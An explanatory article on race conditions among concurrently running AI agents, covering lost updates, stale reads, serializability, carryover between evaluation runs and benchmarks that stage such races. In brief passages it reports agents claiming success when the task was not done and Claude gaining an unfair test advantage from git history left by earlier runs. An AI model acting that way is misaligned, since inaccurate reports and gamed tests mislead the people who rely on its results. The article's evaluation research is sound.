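# Races between concurrent AI agent runs: how shared resources distort behaviour and evaluation

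## What is a race between agent runs?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can edit a file, query a database, send a message or start a program. Many agents now run at the same time, often on the same files, accounts or machines. A race between agent runs occurs when the result depends on the order or timing of actions by different runs. Database designers have dealt with races for decades. With agents, a race can spoil both the work and the tests people use to judge how good an agent is.

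### Agents, runs and shared state

A language model on its own produces only text. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns this text into action. The model proposes a tool call, such as "read this file". A surrounding program, called the harness, extracts the call from the text, checks that the agent has permission, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent harness, which lets the model act, from an evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records every step and grades the result. The two work together in a test.

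A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from the starting state to the score. Some authors call it a "trial" or "rollout". The outcome of a run is the final state of the world, which may differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

Shared state is anything that one run can change and another can read or depend on, such as a file, a database row, a web page or an account balance. Some state is private to one agent, mainly its context, the running text from which the model works. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which urges designers of multi-agent systems to take concurrency seriously, classifies state as shared or private by who else can change it. An agent's mailbox therefore counts as shared, because other agents can put messages into it.

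Tool calls can read shared state or change it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that once an agent reads a value, it stays unchanged in the agent's context. If the file or record then changes, the agent keeps reasoning from the old value until it reads again or is notified of the change. Races arise from this mismatch between the agent's copy and the current state, and slow model inference between calls gives the state more time to change.

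### Ten units in stock

Suppose a shop's stock record for one product shows 10 units. Agent A has an order for 3 units and agent B has an order for 4. Each agent has to read the record, subtract its own order and write the new figure back.

| Step | Action | Stock record | Figure in A's context | Figure in B's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the record | 10 | 10 | none |
| 2 | B reads the record | 10 | 10 | 10 |
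| 3 | A reserves 3 and writes 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | B reserves 4 and writes 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The agents have now promised 7 of the 10 units, so 3 remain, but the record shows 6. If A had finished before B started, B would have read 7 and written 3. The reverse order would also have left the record at 3. As it stands, the next customer who orders 5 units will get a confirmation for goods the shop does not have.

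Both agents subtracted correctly, but A's change disappeared because B started from the same old figure and overwrote it. This is called a lost update, and the database literature described it long before there were language models. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) gives a similar example in which two transactions both read 100, one writes 120, and the other then writes 130. The final value includes the increase of 30 but not the increase of 20.

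*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) defines a race in a way that a program can check: two agents read the same version of an item, each prepares a change, and both save their changes as if that version were still current, with no fresh read after the first save. The definition does not depend on whether the result was good. Khan's earlier drafts had defined a race by its bad outcome, and reviewers objected that this was circular because there was no agreed way to tell which outcomes were valid. Separating the two questions seems right, since one can detect a race from a log but still has to find out whether it did harm.

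The outcome of a race depends largely on the kind of write the tool allows. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a blind write, which sets a value regardless of what was there, from a read-modify-write, whose effect builds on the existing value. In the stock example, both agents used blind writes ("set the record to 6"). If the tool had offered "subtract 4" instead, the record would have ended at 3 whichever agent went first. But subtraction is riskier to retry. An agent that repeats "subtract 4" after a network error removes 8 units, whereas repeating "set to 6" does no further damage.

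Even when the software allows a lost update, the model may avoid it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They first replaced the model with a script to learn what the harness itself would block. Writes through the command shell destroyed a concurrent edit in all three agents, as did the built-in write tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Claude Code's built-in tool blocked writes based on an outdated read. When the researchers used a real model instead of the script, the concurrent edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the model either reread the file before writing or added its text at the end. However, they tested only one model across the three agents, and rereading shortens the interval in which another run can change the file but does not eliminate it.

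The other basic fault is a stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that was correct when the agent read it but has since changed. Suppose B in the same example has no order to fill and only has to tell a customer how many units the shop has. B reads 10, A reserves 3 and writes 7, and B then sends an email offering 10 units. The stock record is correct because no update was lost, but B has offered 3 units that are already reserved. Yang and colleagues give an example from programming, in which one agent reads a utility file and writes new code that calls a function in it, while a second agent renames that function. Each change works by itself, but together they break the program, which tries to import a name that no longer exists.

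### The serial-order test

An execution is serializable if its result could also have come from running the agents one after another in some order. This is the standard test of concurrent work. Lyu and colleagues spell out two requirements for agents. Each agent must have seen, at every read, what it would have seen at its place in that order, and every piece of shared state must end as that order would have left it. The lost update in the stock example fails both requirements, because the second agent read 10 when it should have read 7 or 6, and the final stock was 6 when either order would have left 3.

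We can find such failures in a log mechanically. Berenson and colleagues define two actions as conflicting if they come from different transactions, touch the same item, and at least one of them is a write. For each conflict, we draw an arrow from the transaction that acted first to the one that acted second. Here the agents are the transactions. A read the stock record before B wrote it, so one arrow goes from A to B. B read it before A wrote it, so another goes from B to A. The arrows form a loop, so running the agents one after the other, in either order, is not consistent with both arrows. An execution whose arrows form no loop is always serializable.

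The test is useful because nobody has to specify the right answer in advance. Suppose A and B each want 6 of the 10 units. Whichever comes first gets them, and a shop would normally accept either result. Both results pass the test, and the only one that fails is the result in which each agent gets its 6. Fauna's *Demystifying Database Systems, Part 2* explains that if every transaction is correct when nothing else is running, serializability guarantees that running them together will not introduce a race that corrupts the database. A developer can then concentrate on getting each transaction right by itself.

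For agents, that guarantee depends on each one completing its task when run alone from a suitable starting state, an assumption Lyu and colleagues state explicitly. Real agents sometimes fail even when run alone. If A misreads an order for 3 units as an order for 5, running the agents one after the other leaves 1 unit in stock whichever agent goes first, and a concurrent run that also leaves 1 passes the test with the wrong number. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so an evaluator has to determine whether some serial order could have produced the observed result, and one serial rerun may not be enough to tell.

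Serializability can also allow a stale read. It allows the email offering 10 units, because the same email and the same stock record would have resulted if B had finished its whole task before A began. In Fauna's example, a man withdraws his last $50 from a cash machine and gets a receipt showing a balance of $50. Serializability allows this because the database may treat the balance check as if it came before the withdrawal. A stronger guarantee, strict serializability, rules this out by requiring that if one transaction finished before another started, the equivalent order must also put it first. Even strict serializability would allow the email, since A and B overlapped in time.

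Preserving everyone's work also does not make the combined work coherent. Khan had several agents write to one shared text, with and without a check that refused any save based on an outdated version. The check kept every contribution. According to a language-model judge, 100% of the finished texts contradicted themselves with the check and 85.6% without it, because the check also kept the disagreements between contributions. Khan's check guarantees less than serializability does, so the experiment does not measure the serial-order test directly. But the order of reads and writes has nothing to do with whether two paragraphs agree, so a stronger guarantee would not obviously have helped.

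### Races, contention and carryover

The faults so far are races over data. Two other kinds of interference often get the same name, and they need different cures.

Contention for capacity arises when runs need more of some limited resource than there is. Let A and B now handle different products, so that they have no record in common, but let them use one account that may send 100 requests a minute to the stock service. A looks up a long catalogue and uses the whole allowance. The service then refuses B's reservation. Every figure B read was true, and no run overwrote anything. A larger allowance would cure the problem, and would have done nothing for the lost update. Memory, processor time and disk space can run short in the same way. (Database papers often use "contention" for competition over a single record as well, which is one source of the confusion.)

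*ClashBench* (2026) is a set of 268 test cases in which an agent's task collides with something already in use. It sorts these collisions into four kinds. Passive overwrite, where a system silently accepts a second commitment that conflicts with the first, is closest to the lost update. Quota exhaustion is contention for capacity. The other two kinds fall between these. In a name collision, two tasks need the same named thing, such as a meeting room, and in a lease or lock collision, someone else already holds it. In these last two cases the system usually rejects the second task, so the agent learns that there is a conflict, which it would not learn from a lost update.

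Carryover is interference through something an earlier run left behind. Suppose run A set the stock to 7 last night, and this morning run B starts a task whose author assumed a stock of 10. The runs never overlapped, so timing played no part. The serial-order test can't detect carryover, because runs that happen one after the other always pass it.

Carryover and races can overlap, because a run can end while one of its writes is still waiting to take effect. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, created this case deliberately by having a first run request a delayed write to a service that a second run also used. Whenever there was a delay, the write took effect after the second run had set its own starting value and changed that run's score. The effect came from a finished run, as in carryover, but depended on timing, as in a race. Because the delays were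 part of the design, the experiment shows how the fault works but not how common it is.

### Who was meant to share what

Interference between runs counts as a fault in the agents, the system or the measurement, depending on what the runs were supposed to share.

Some agents are meant to share resources. Mraz and colleagues describe a team of coding agents removing an outdated argument from Django, a web framework. The plan gave two agents separate parts of the code, but both also wrote to one test file, and one version replaced the other. The tests still passed because they were running against the wrong setup. Handling each other's changes is part of the team's job, so its score ought to reflect the lost work. Mraz and colleagues blame the orchestrator, the program that assigns the subtasks, and argue that a better model would not have helped. That may be too strong, given the 99 runs in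 which a model protected a concurrent edit by reading again or appending, but it is a fair warning against relying on such behaviour.

Other agents share a system but have unrelated tasks. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many services under common control. A faulty update had left several services on a bad software image, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy, or "canary", of one of those services for a later release. A listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds B read which image the service was using, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the services on its list, which did not include the canary. A's final check showed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. Both agents reported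 success, but the canary was still on the bad image, waiting for live traffic.

Running the agents one after the other could not have produced that result in either order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so requiring each to write only to its own objects would not have prevented the fault. Grading the agents individually would probably miss it too, since each more or less followed its instructions. Yang and colleagues similarly complain that a benchmark's overall success rate doesn't separate failures caused by weak agents from those caused by stale reads.

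Evaluation runs are usually meant to be separate. Suppose the two stock orders are test runs that the harness has mistakenly pointed at one database. The grader for A checks for 7, but the value is 6, so A fails even though it did everything its task required. Making the runs serializable would not fix the score, because the value would then be 3. Serial order is the wrong standard here because each run must produce the result it would have produced alone. That requires isolation, such as a separate copy of the database for each run.

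The same overwriting is thus part of the task for the coding team but a measurement error here, because the two scores are meant to measure different things. A team's score is meant to measure how well several agents manage a common system, so one agent's writes belong to the conditions under test. A benchmark score is normally meant to measure how one agent performs from a known starting state. Another run's writes are not part of that state and can raise or lower the score. Anthropic warns that leftover files and exhausted resources make runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. It also reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of past code changes) left by earlier runs.

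Inherited state doesn't distort a measurement when the evaluator chooses it and discloses it. Casheekar and Tangirala accept persistence as part of a task, provided the analysis treats the connected runs as one unit instead of counting them as independent trials. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests carryover itself. For tasks that involve a whole machine, its harness replays an earlier agent's commands in a fresh environment and saves the resulting files, installed packages and running processes. Each new run starts from its own copy of that saved state, so the agents have to deal with what the earlier one left behind but can't disturb each other.

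## Why are language-model agents prone to races?

Language-model agents are more prone to races than ordinary programs because they take far longer to act on what they read, and because they read so much as they work.

### From reading to acting

In a stale read, an agent reads, say, a configuration file, and the harness adds the contents to the context. While the model works out its next step, another run changes the file. The harness then executes a tool call based on the old contents. Yang and colleagues call the underlying imbalance a "temporal asymmetry": a simple tool call takes milliseconds, but the inference between calls takes seconds to minutes.

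Lyu and colleagues explain that harnesses only add to the end of the context so that the inference software can reuse its calculations for the earlier text. When an agent reads a value a second time, the old value therefore stays in the context and the newer one appears further down. The model then has to work out which of its earlier conclusions depended on the old value.

Reading a file again may not always stop an agent from acting on outdated information. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information about a user makes something in an assistant's memory untrue. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not necessarily act on the new information, and they had particular trouble when one change implied others. This evidence is only suggestive here, because the scenarios involve facts about a person rather than files that other agents edit.

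*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) turns the sequence into a formal definition, under the name "stale generation". Agent A reads an item, agent B writes a different value to that item, and A then writes something of its own:

A's read time < B's write time < A's write time

The definition covers more than lost updates, because A may write to a different item from the one it read. For example, A may write a call to a function after another agent has renamed it. The paper uses a model checker, a program that searches through the possible orders of events in a small abstract system, to show that two agents and one item are enough to produce the fault. However, the formal condition requires only that A read the item, not that A's output depended on it, so it can also include harmless cases.

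### How the length of the window changes the odds

A simple model gives a feel for how much the delay matters. Let T be the length of the window, from the read to the action that relies on it. Let r be the average rate at which other runs make conflicting writes, meaning writes to something the agent has read. Now cut the window into many short slices of length dt. The chance that no conflicting write arrives in a given slice is about 1 − r·dt. If writes arrive independently of one another, we can multiply these chances together, and the product approaches exp(−rT) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one conflicting write is therefore

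P = 1 − exp(−rT)

The table shows the results if each of the other agents makes one conflicting write every ten minutes on average. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

| Window | One other agent | Nine other agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.002% | 0.015% |
| 60 seconds | 9.5% | 59% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 99.99% |

When T is 10 milliseconds, the risk from one other agent is about one in 60,000, and a programmer might never see the fault. At 60 seconds, the risk is nearly one in ten. The last row matters because T can be much longer than a single stretch of inference. If an agent reads a file at the start of a task and uses what it learned ten minutes later, T is ten minutes, even if every step in between was quick.

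Faster models would reduce the risk by shortening the window. When rT is small, P is close to rT, so halving the window roughly halves the risk. When many agents are writing, halving the window reduces the risk by a smaller proportion. With nine agents, for example, cutting it from 60 seconds to 30 lowers the risk only from 59% to 36%.

The assumption of independent arrivals is doubtful for agents. A program that splits up a job often starts all its agents together, so their reads and writes may bunch. Bunching can raise or lower the risk. Ten writes in one burst affect fewer windows than ten writes spread over an hour, but an agent that reads just before the burst is almost certain to be working from old values. The formula also gives only the chance that something the agent read has changed, and many such changes are harmless.

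### Reading widely

Agents tend to read far more than they need. Lyu and colleagues describe them searching entire code repositories and listing whole groups of services for context. Each extra item has its own writers, which raises r. If an agent relies on nine records and somebody changes each one every ten minutes, it has a 59% chance of a conflict in 60 seconds. The chance is the same for an agent that relies on one record if nine other agents each write to it every ten minutes.

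Most of what an agent reads may have no bearing on its plan. Lyu et al. give the example of a colleague adding one log line to a file of standing instructions that the agent has read, which leaves the plan as good as before. Reading widely therefore produces some harmful conflicts and many harmless ones, and software that looks only for overlap between reads and writes can't tell them apart.

Even the overlap is hard to establish, because nobody has a full list of what the agent read. Khan built a system that reconstructs each agent's reads from its web traffic, but Lyu and colleagues report that it missed 74% of the reads in one coding workload.

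An agent can also use a list of objects to infer what does not exist. An agent that lists the services in a cluster relies on the list being complete, but another run can make it incomplete by creating a new service, without changing any of those listed. Database researchers call the new item a phantom. A phantom was central to the Kubernetes case in the previous section.

### The canary case, second by second

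In that case, agent A was repairing services that were running a faulty image while agent B created a canary of one of them, geo. The table lists Lyu and colleagues' timings and the information that was out of date at each point.

| Time | What happened | What was out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A faulty update left geo, profile and reservation on a bad image | Nothing |
| Before 4.5 s | A listed the services and found these three | Nothing |
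| 4.5 s | B read geo's image, which was the bad one | Nothing |
| 6.1 s | B created the canary from that image | A's list, which lacked the canary |
| 8.2 s | A put the right image on the three services | A's list, and now B's reading of geo |
| End | Both agents reported success | The canary was still on the bad image |

When B created the canary at 6.1 seconds, geo was still on the bad image, so B's reading was current. It became outdated 2.1 seconds later. Rereading before writing protected the concurrent edits in Li and colleagues' tests, but here it would have returned the same value and would not have saved the canary.

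A did act on outdated information, because its list of services had been incomplete for 2.1 seconds. Whether a program would catch this depends on what it counts as an item. If it counts the list itself, the case meets the definition of stale generation, because B changed the list between A's read and A's write. If it counts only the individual services, it would find nothing wrong, because A hadn't read the canary.

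The arrows from the serial-order test show why neither order of the two agents fits. A listed the services before B added one, so A has to come first, but B read geo's image before A replaced it, so B also has to come first.

Both arrows run from a read by one agent to a write by the other. Keeping the agents' writes separate therefore doesn't help, because it doesn't restrict what each agent reads. Anthropic's Claude Code tells agents in a team to work on separate sets of files, and A and B already complied with that kind of rule. The failure was in the relationship between the canary and geo, which were supposed to match but were written by different agents. To protect that relationship by dividing up the cluster, an operator would also have to stop B from reading geo while A was working, which would prevent B from doing its whole task of copying geo.

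Giving each agent a private copy of the system and merging the copies afterwards would fail for a similar reason. A's copy would contain three repaired services and B's copy one new service. No object would have changed in both, so a merge that checks for conflicting edits would find none and keep the bad canary. Nobody can simply copy a live cluster that customers are using, either.

Running the agents together took 31.8 seconds, against 50.2 seconds one after the other. The price of those 18 seconds was a fault that nobody would notice at first, because the canary had no running instances and would do nothing until the next release sent traffic to it. (When Lyu and colleagues later replay the case, they put A's repair at 15.7 seconds instead of 8.2. B had again read the bad image before the repair, and it is the order that matters.)

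The canary case is one of ten pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to conflict. Uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of the trials on those pairs, but this doesn't show how often conflicts happen in practice, because ordinary pairs of tasks may rarely conflict.

### Are coordination failures really races?

Yang and colleagues believe that races are common, and that many failures researchers attribute to poor coordination or communication between agents are really failures of concurrency control, the part of a system that keeps simultaneous operations from interfering with one another. They restrict this claim to systems whose agents read or change shared state during long inference. They accept that weak reasoning or planning may be the bigger problem when agents have separate inputs.

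They argue this by redescribing familiar failures as races. In what they call a stale correction, agent A broadcasts a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. B's message was clear but reached C too late, although the failure looks like bad communication. In another of their cases, set in shared game worlds such as Minecraft, an agent acts on a message about a situation that a third agent has since changed. Mailboxes and game worlds are both shared state, so both failures have the same form as a stale read.

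Yang and colleagues seem right at least that a race can easily look like a communication problem. To show that it often does, they cite failure rates from two earlier studies. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that seven open-source multi-agent systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which each agent holds only a piece of the data and the team has to compute an answer from all of it. The table compares the causes that Yang and colleagues assign with the original definitions.

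| Failure | Rate cited | Cause according to Yang and colleagues | Original definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature submission (Silo-Bench) | 37.2% | Missing synchronisation barriers | An agent submits before hearing from enough of the others |
| Consensus failure (Silo-Bench) | 29.9% | Concurrent conflicting states | The agents submit more than one distinct answer |
| Inter-agent misalignment (MAST) | 36.9% | Stale reads, inconsistent state | Any of six behaviours, such as ignoring another agent's input |

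None of the original definitions refers to a value that changed after an agent read it. Yang and colleagues added the causes afterwards, and they do not report checking the logs to see whether timing caused the failures in particular runs. The rates therefore do not measure how many failures races caused.

In MAST the mismatch is clear from the six behaviours, which are ignoring input (1.9%), restarting a conversation unexpectedly (2.2%), proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.85%) and doing something that doesn't match one's own reasoning (13.2%). The last, which is the most common, doesn't require a second agent. Cemri and colleagues blame agents' failure to grasp what other agents need to know. In one of their examples, which faster inference would not have prevented, an agent didn't pass on the required format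 of a username, and its supervisor kept trying to log in with the wrong one.

Some of the traces with these labels may still involve races. An agent that appears to ignore another agent's message may have acted before the message arrived. But many of the traces are very unlikely to contain a race between simultaneous agents. MetaGPT, a framework for simulated software teams, accounts for 430 of the 1,642, and Lyu and colleagues list it among the systems that run one agent at a time. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, cite MetaGPT as a setting for stale reads. Lyu and colleagues are also inconsistent, since they cite the misalignment category as evidence that races are "already documented at scale".

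The 36.9% figure is also out of date, as the six rates in the final version add up to about 32%. The higher figure probably came from an earlier version, since Agent Communications Vault's notes on that version, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, give 37%.

Stale reads are even less likely in Silo-Bench, because its pieces of data never change and its harness already provides a barrier between rounds. All the agents act at once in each round, and a message sent in one round arrives at the start of the next. In a typical premature submission, an agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 of the others when it submitted 208 as its answer. The correct answer was 114. The agent was wrong because it had too few values, not because any were stale. A rule against submitting early would have prevented the error, so "missing synchronisation barriers" is a reasonable description of the remedy.

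Yang and colleagues also add 37.2% and 29.9% and report the total as 67.1% "of failures". Both percentages are shares of all the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, including successful ones, and some runs count towards both. The counts imply 301 runs, of which 112 had a premature submission, 90 had a consensus failure and 67 had both. So 135 runs, or 45% of the total, had at least one of the two. Only 148 runs failed, so the two labels could cover up to nine in ten failures. Correcting the sum therefore does not make the problem look smaller, and the cause remains as uncertain as before.

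Yang and colleagues then treat the benchmark's "relative coordination cost", the percentage by which a team's success rate falls below a single agent's, as a penalty for concurrency. In the 50-agent version of the hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data succeeded 26.7% of the time, while a team whose members each saw a fiftieth of the data never succeeded, a loss of 100%. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of splitting up the information with the effect of acting at the same time.

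Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents exchange information well enough but fail to combine it. Three of these researchers, including Xin Yang, also wrote the position paper, so the two interpretations of the data come partly from the same people. Some outside evidence supports the interpretation that the agents fail at reasoning. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, teams reached 30.1% accuracy when each agent held part of the evidence, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all of it. The paper attributes the gap to agents settling on the evidence they had in common without asking what the others might know.

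Agents could have lost updates in the Silo-Bench runs where they communicated through shared files, because if two agents wrote to the same file at once, the later write replaced the earlier one. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 31.5% of the time with shared files and 40.4% with broadcast messages. Overwritten files might account for some of that difference, but Liu and colleagues attribute it to poor reasoning about shared state and do not report how many overwrites occurred.

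Experiments that change how agents share their work are better evidence. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a system of coding agents that scored 63.3% when each agent had its own working copy of the code and 55.5% when all of them shared one. The team sharing a copy did worse than a single agent, which scored 57.2%. We would expect this if the agents were damaging each other's work, although sharing a copy might also hurt them in other ways.

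Two more of their examples are weaker evidence. CodeR, another coding system, resolved 22% of its issues with a graph that put dependent tasks in order and 10% without it, but the graph presumably helps with planning as well as timing. MegaAgent finished in 800 seconds with parallel groups and 4,505 seconds without them, which shows why people want concurrency but has no bearing on races.

### Objections to the concurrency view

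Database engineers already prevent races with locks and transactions, but Yang and colleagues argue that agent designers can't simply borrow these tools. They point out that agents behave differently from one attempt to the next and that inference is expensive, so making an agent wait or start again is far more expensive than doing the same to a database transaction. The researchers think the branches and automatic tests that software teams already use are a good start, but that agents need them in a form that makes clear what is isolated and what can be undone.

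Yang and colleagues argue that shared data can be wrong even when all copies of it match. Some data structures guarantee matching copies by merging simultaneous changes automatically, and others hold that this is enough. The canary case supports Yang and colleagues, because every copy of the cluster's records could show the canary on the bad image.

The most serious objection is that capable models can resolve conflicts themselves, by talking to one another or by checking before they write. The AutoGen framework, for example, relies largely on conversation to coordinate agents. Yang and colleagues answer that a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the models are. They add that negotiation requires extra compute for inference, that nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights, and that there is no data to train models to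 coordinate this way.

Their point about numbers agrees with the formula, in which P approaches 1 as r increases. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about what a model does once there is a conflict. Results on that question depend heavily on the set-up. In all 99 of Li and colleagues' valid runs, the model preserved the concurrent edit. But when Khan had four agents write to one shared entry in a store that kept only the last write, there were silent overwrites in all 20 trials.

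Discussing the canary, Lyu and colleagues write, "No stronger model would act differently". This is convincing for B, which at 6.1 seconds had no sign that anyone was about to repair geo. It is less convincing for A, whose final check showed the canary. A more thorough agent might have checked which image the canary was running before deciding that it was not part of the incident.

Lyu and colleagues rely on models' judgement in their own remedy. Their software notifies an agent when something it has read has changed, and the agent decides what to redo. They therefore accept that a model can deal with a conflict it knows about. But an agent may never find out about the conflict, and greater ability does not help with a change it cannot detect from its context.

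Some of the failure rates above are probably obsolete. Cemri and colleagues tested mainly the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, and Liu and colleagues used three open models that newer ones have since overtaken. Failures caused by weak reasoning should have become less common as models improved. Races may not have, because better models also take on longer tasks, and an agent that works for hours can rely on something it read hours ago, which another run may have changed since.

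## How are races staged in a controlled environment?

A race depends on timing, so running the same agents again may not reproduce it. To study one, researchers have to control part of the run, such as the tool calls, when a file changes or the order in which the agents act. Tighter control makes it easier to identify what caused a fault, but makes the experiment less like ordinary use.

### Replaying fixed tool calls

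Casheekar and Tangirala controlled almost everything in their replay experiment of August 2026, which used no language model. A small program replayed a fixed list of tool calls in AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated tasks and tools, so the "agent" did the same thing every time. Each run started with a fresh copy of its task, and state could carry over only through a small web service on the same machine. The service stored values and could wait before applying a write it had accepted. The researchers set this delay to 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds and ran each policy 50 times at each delay, for 200 trials per policy.

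One part of the experiment tested how the timing of scoring affects the results. Each run requested a write and ended as soon as the service acknowledged the request, whether or not the write had taken effect. When the evaluator scored at that moment, it counted 50 of the 200 writes as successes, all of them with zero delay. When it waited for each write to finish, it counted all 200. The tool calls were identical, so the difference was entirely due to when the evaluator scored.

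The researchers also tried cancelling any pending write and confirming that it could no longer take effect. This again gave 50 successes, but the other 150 writes really had failed. Under immediate scoring, 150 writes were also scored as failures, but they took effect within about a quarter of a second. With a control tool that returned only after its write had finished, the time of scoring made no difference in 600 trials.

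The other part of the experiment used pairs of runs. In each pair, run A requested a write to the service and ended. Run B then began, set the stored value to its own starting value, and passed if that value was still there at scoring. The table shows one pair that shares a stored value, with and without a delay.

| Step | Zero delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| A requests its write and ends | The write takes effect at once | The write is pending |
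| B starts and sets its own value | B's value replaces A's | The service holds B's value |
| Time passes before scoring | Nothing is pending | A's write replaces B's value |
| The evaluator scores B | Pass | Fail |

At zero delay, A's write had already finished when B set its value, so B overwrote it and none of the 50 pairs showed any effect. With a delay, B set its value too early to help, like a reset performed while an old operation is still pending.

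The researchers compared this shared arrangement with four others.

| Condition | What differs | Pairs in which A changed B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state | A and B use the same stored value | 150 of 200 |
| Separate keys | The service stores each run's value under its own name | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset | The harness waits for A's write to end, restores B's value and checks it before B begins | 0 of 200 |
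| No-write control | A requests no write | 0 of 200 |
| Reversed order | B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

Two of the conditions, separate keys and verified reset, are remedies. With separate keys, A's late write still happens, but it goes to a key B never reads. With a verified reset, the two runs still share a value, and the remedy works only because the harness waits before resetting it. The other two conditions test whether A's late write is what makes B fail. If B had failed for an unrelated reason, it would also have failed when A wrote nothing. The order of the runs would not have mattered if A's presence alone were enough to cause the failure.

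The 75% rate (150 of 200 pairs) reflects only the choice of delays. Three of the four delays were above zero, and every pair with such a delay showed the effect. If Casheekar and Tangirala had tested only 0 and 25 milliseconds, the same fault would have appeared in half the pairs. The 50 repetitions don't improve the estimate, because they repeat one constructed situation and confirm that its timing is stable. Estimating how common the problem is would require finding out how often real benchmarks leave writes pending on a service that later runs use.

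The replay also can't show what an agent would have done. A real agent in B's place might have reread the stored value and corrected it, or relied on it and made further mistakes.

### Giving live agents overlapping tasks

The most direct way to include a model's behaviour is to run real agents together on tasks that involve the same objects. Existing benchmarks rarely provide such tasks. Lyu and colleagues found that tasks never compete for the same object in WorkBench, a simulated office with email and calendars, or in AIOpsLab, where agents repair faults on a live cluster. They therefore took five tasks from each benchmark and wrote a conflicting task for a second agent to accompany each one. These are the ten conflicting pairs that include the canary case.

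For each pair, the researchers also used the serial-order test to write down conditions that the final state had to meet. They ran ten trials of every pair under each way of coordinating the agents, including a baseline in which the agents worked one after the other. Without this baseline, a failure might just mean that the tasks were too hard.

Lyu and colleagues discarded and repeated any trial in which the model provider slowed down or dropped the connection. This keeps competition for capacity out of a test of races over data, but agents in ordinary use do meet such delays, and these can change which agent acts first.

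*CooperBench* (2026) creates overlap through ordinary programming work. It takes a code repository at a fixed point in its history and gives two agents one new feature each to implement. Each agent sees only its own feature, but the two features need changes to code that affects them both. The benchmark has 34 pools of such features, and a pool of six yields 15 pairs. Every feature has its own tests and a reference solution, which help establish that the features can coexist and where they might conflict.

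These set-ups fix the tasks but leave the timing to the agents. In the canary case, for example, A's repair came several seconds later in one run than in another. The agents may therefore avoid a collision by luck, and a trial that passes this way gets the same score as one in which they coordinated well. The evaluator has to check the log to see whether the conflicting actions overlapped. Ten trials is also a small sample for a fault that depends on timing. Even if all ten pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05).

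### Changing the environment during a run

An evaluator can get more control by replacing the other agent with a script. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,120 scenarios, all on a simulated phone whose messages, calendar and other apps can change while the agent works. In one example, the user plans to view a property with a friend called Kaida, and the agent has to update the calendar if Kaida's scripted reply suggests a different property or time.

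Gaia2 runs on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE). The platform's clock keeps moving while the model generates text, so an event can arrive during a long stretch of reasoning. The designer can schedule an event for a particular time or for some interval after another event. A separate setting controls which events the agent receives as notifications. Gaia2's noise tests also add irrelevant events such as new emails, by default ten a minute according to *ARE* (2025).

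A slow server could make a model appear to think for longer than it did. To prevent this, Froger and colleagues pause the simulation while they wait for a response, then move the clock forward by a simulated thinking time, so an outage or rate limit at the provider doesn't give the script extra time to make changes.

An agent faces a stale read only if a value changes after the agent reads it and before the agent uses it, and an event tied to the clock may fall outside that interval. Suppose a meeting's room changes two minutes into a scenario. A fast agent may have finished by then, and a slow one may not have looked up the room yet, so neither acts on an outdated value. This isn't a flaw in Gaia2, which is designed to test whether agents adapt and keep to time, but anyone using it to compare how models handle stale reads would also be measuring their speed.

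In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own actions trigger a change in the environment. In the clinic-booking task, the portal first shows the agent where a session will take place. When the agent next makes a booking request, the software moves the session without announcing it, and does so only once. Before any agent runs, scripted checks confirm that the change happens at the right point and affects nothing else, and that the task can still be completed. In a control condition, the software moves an unrelated session instead, which would reveal any harm caused by the mechanism that makes the change.

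Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 cases when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. It booked correctly in 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder to check the original page, with a link, and in 15 of 16 when the page showed the current location. The location changed in all three conditions, so the experiment measures the effect of what the agent saw at confirmation. The 15 successes show that the task was well within the model's ability.

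Kadu and colleagues' other main task has an agent approve an insurance claim under a policy whose limit changes:

approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

A test has to change a value by enough to change the correct answer. For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible and a $1,000 limit, the correct amount is $800. If the limit falls to $500 after the agent reads it, the correct amount falls to $500, but if the limit falls only to $850, the amount stays at $800 and the stale read does no harm.

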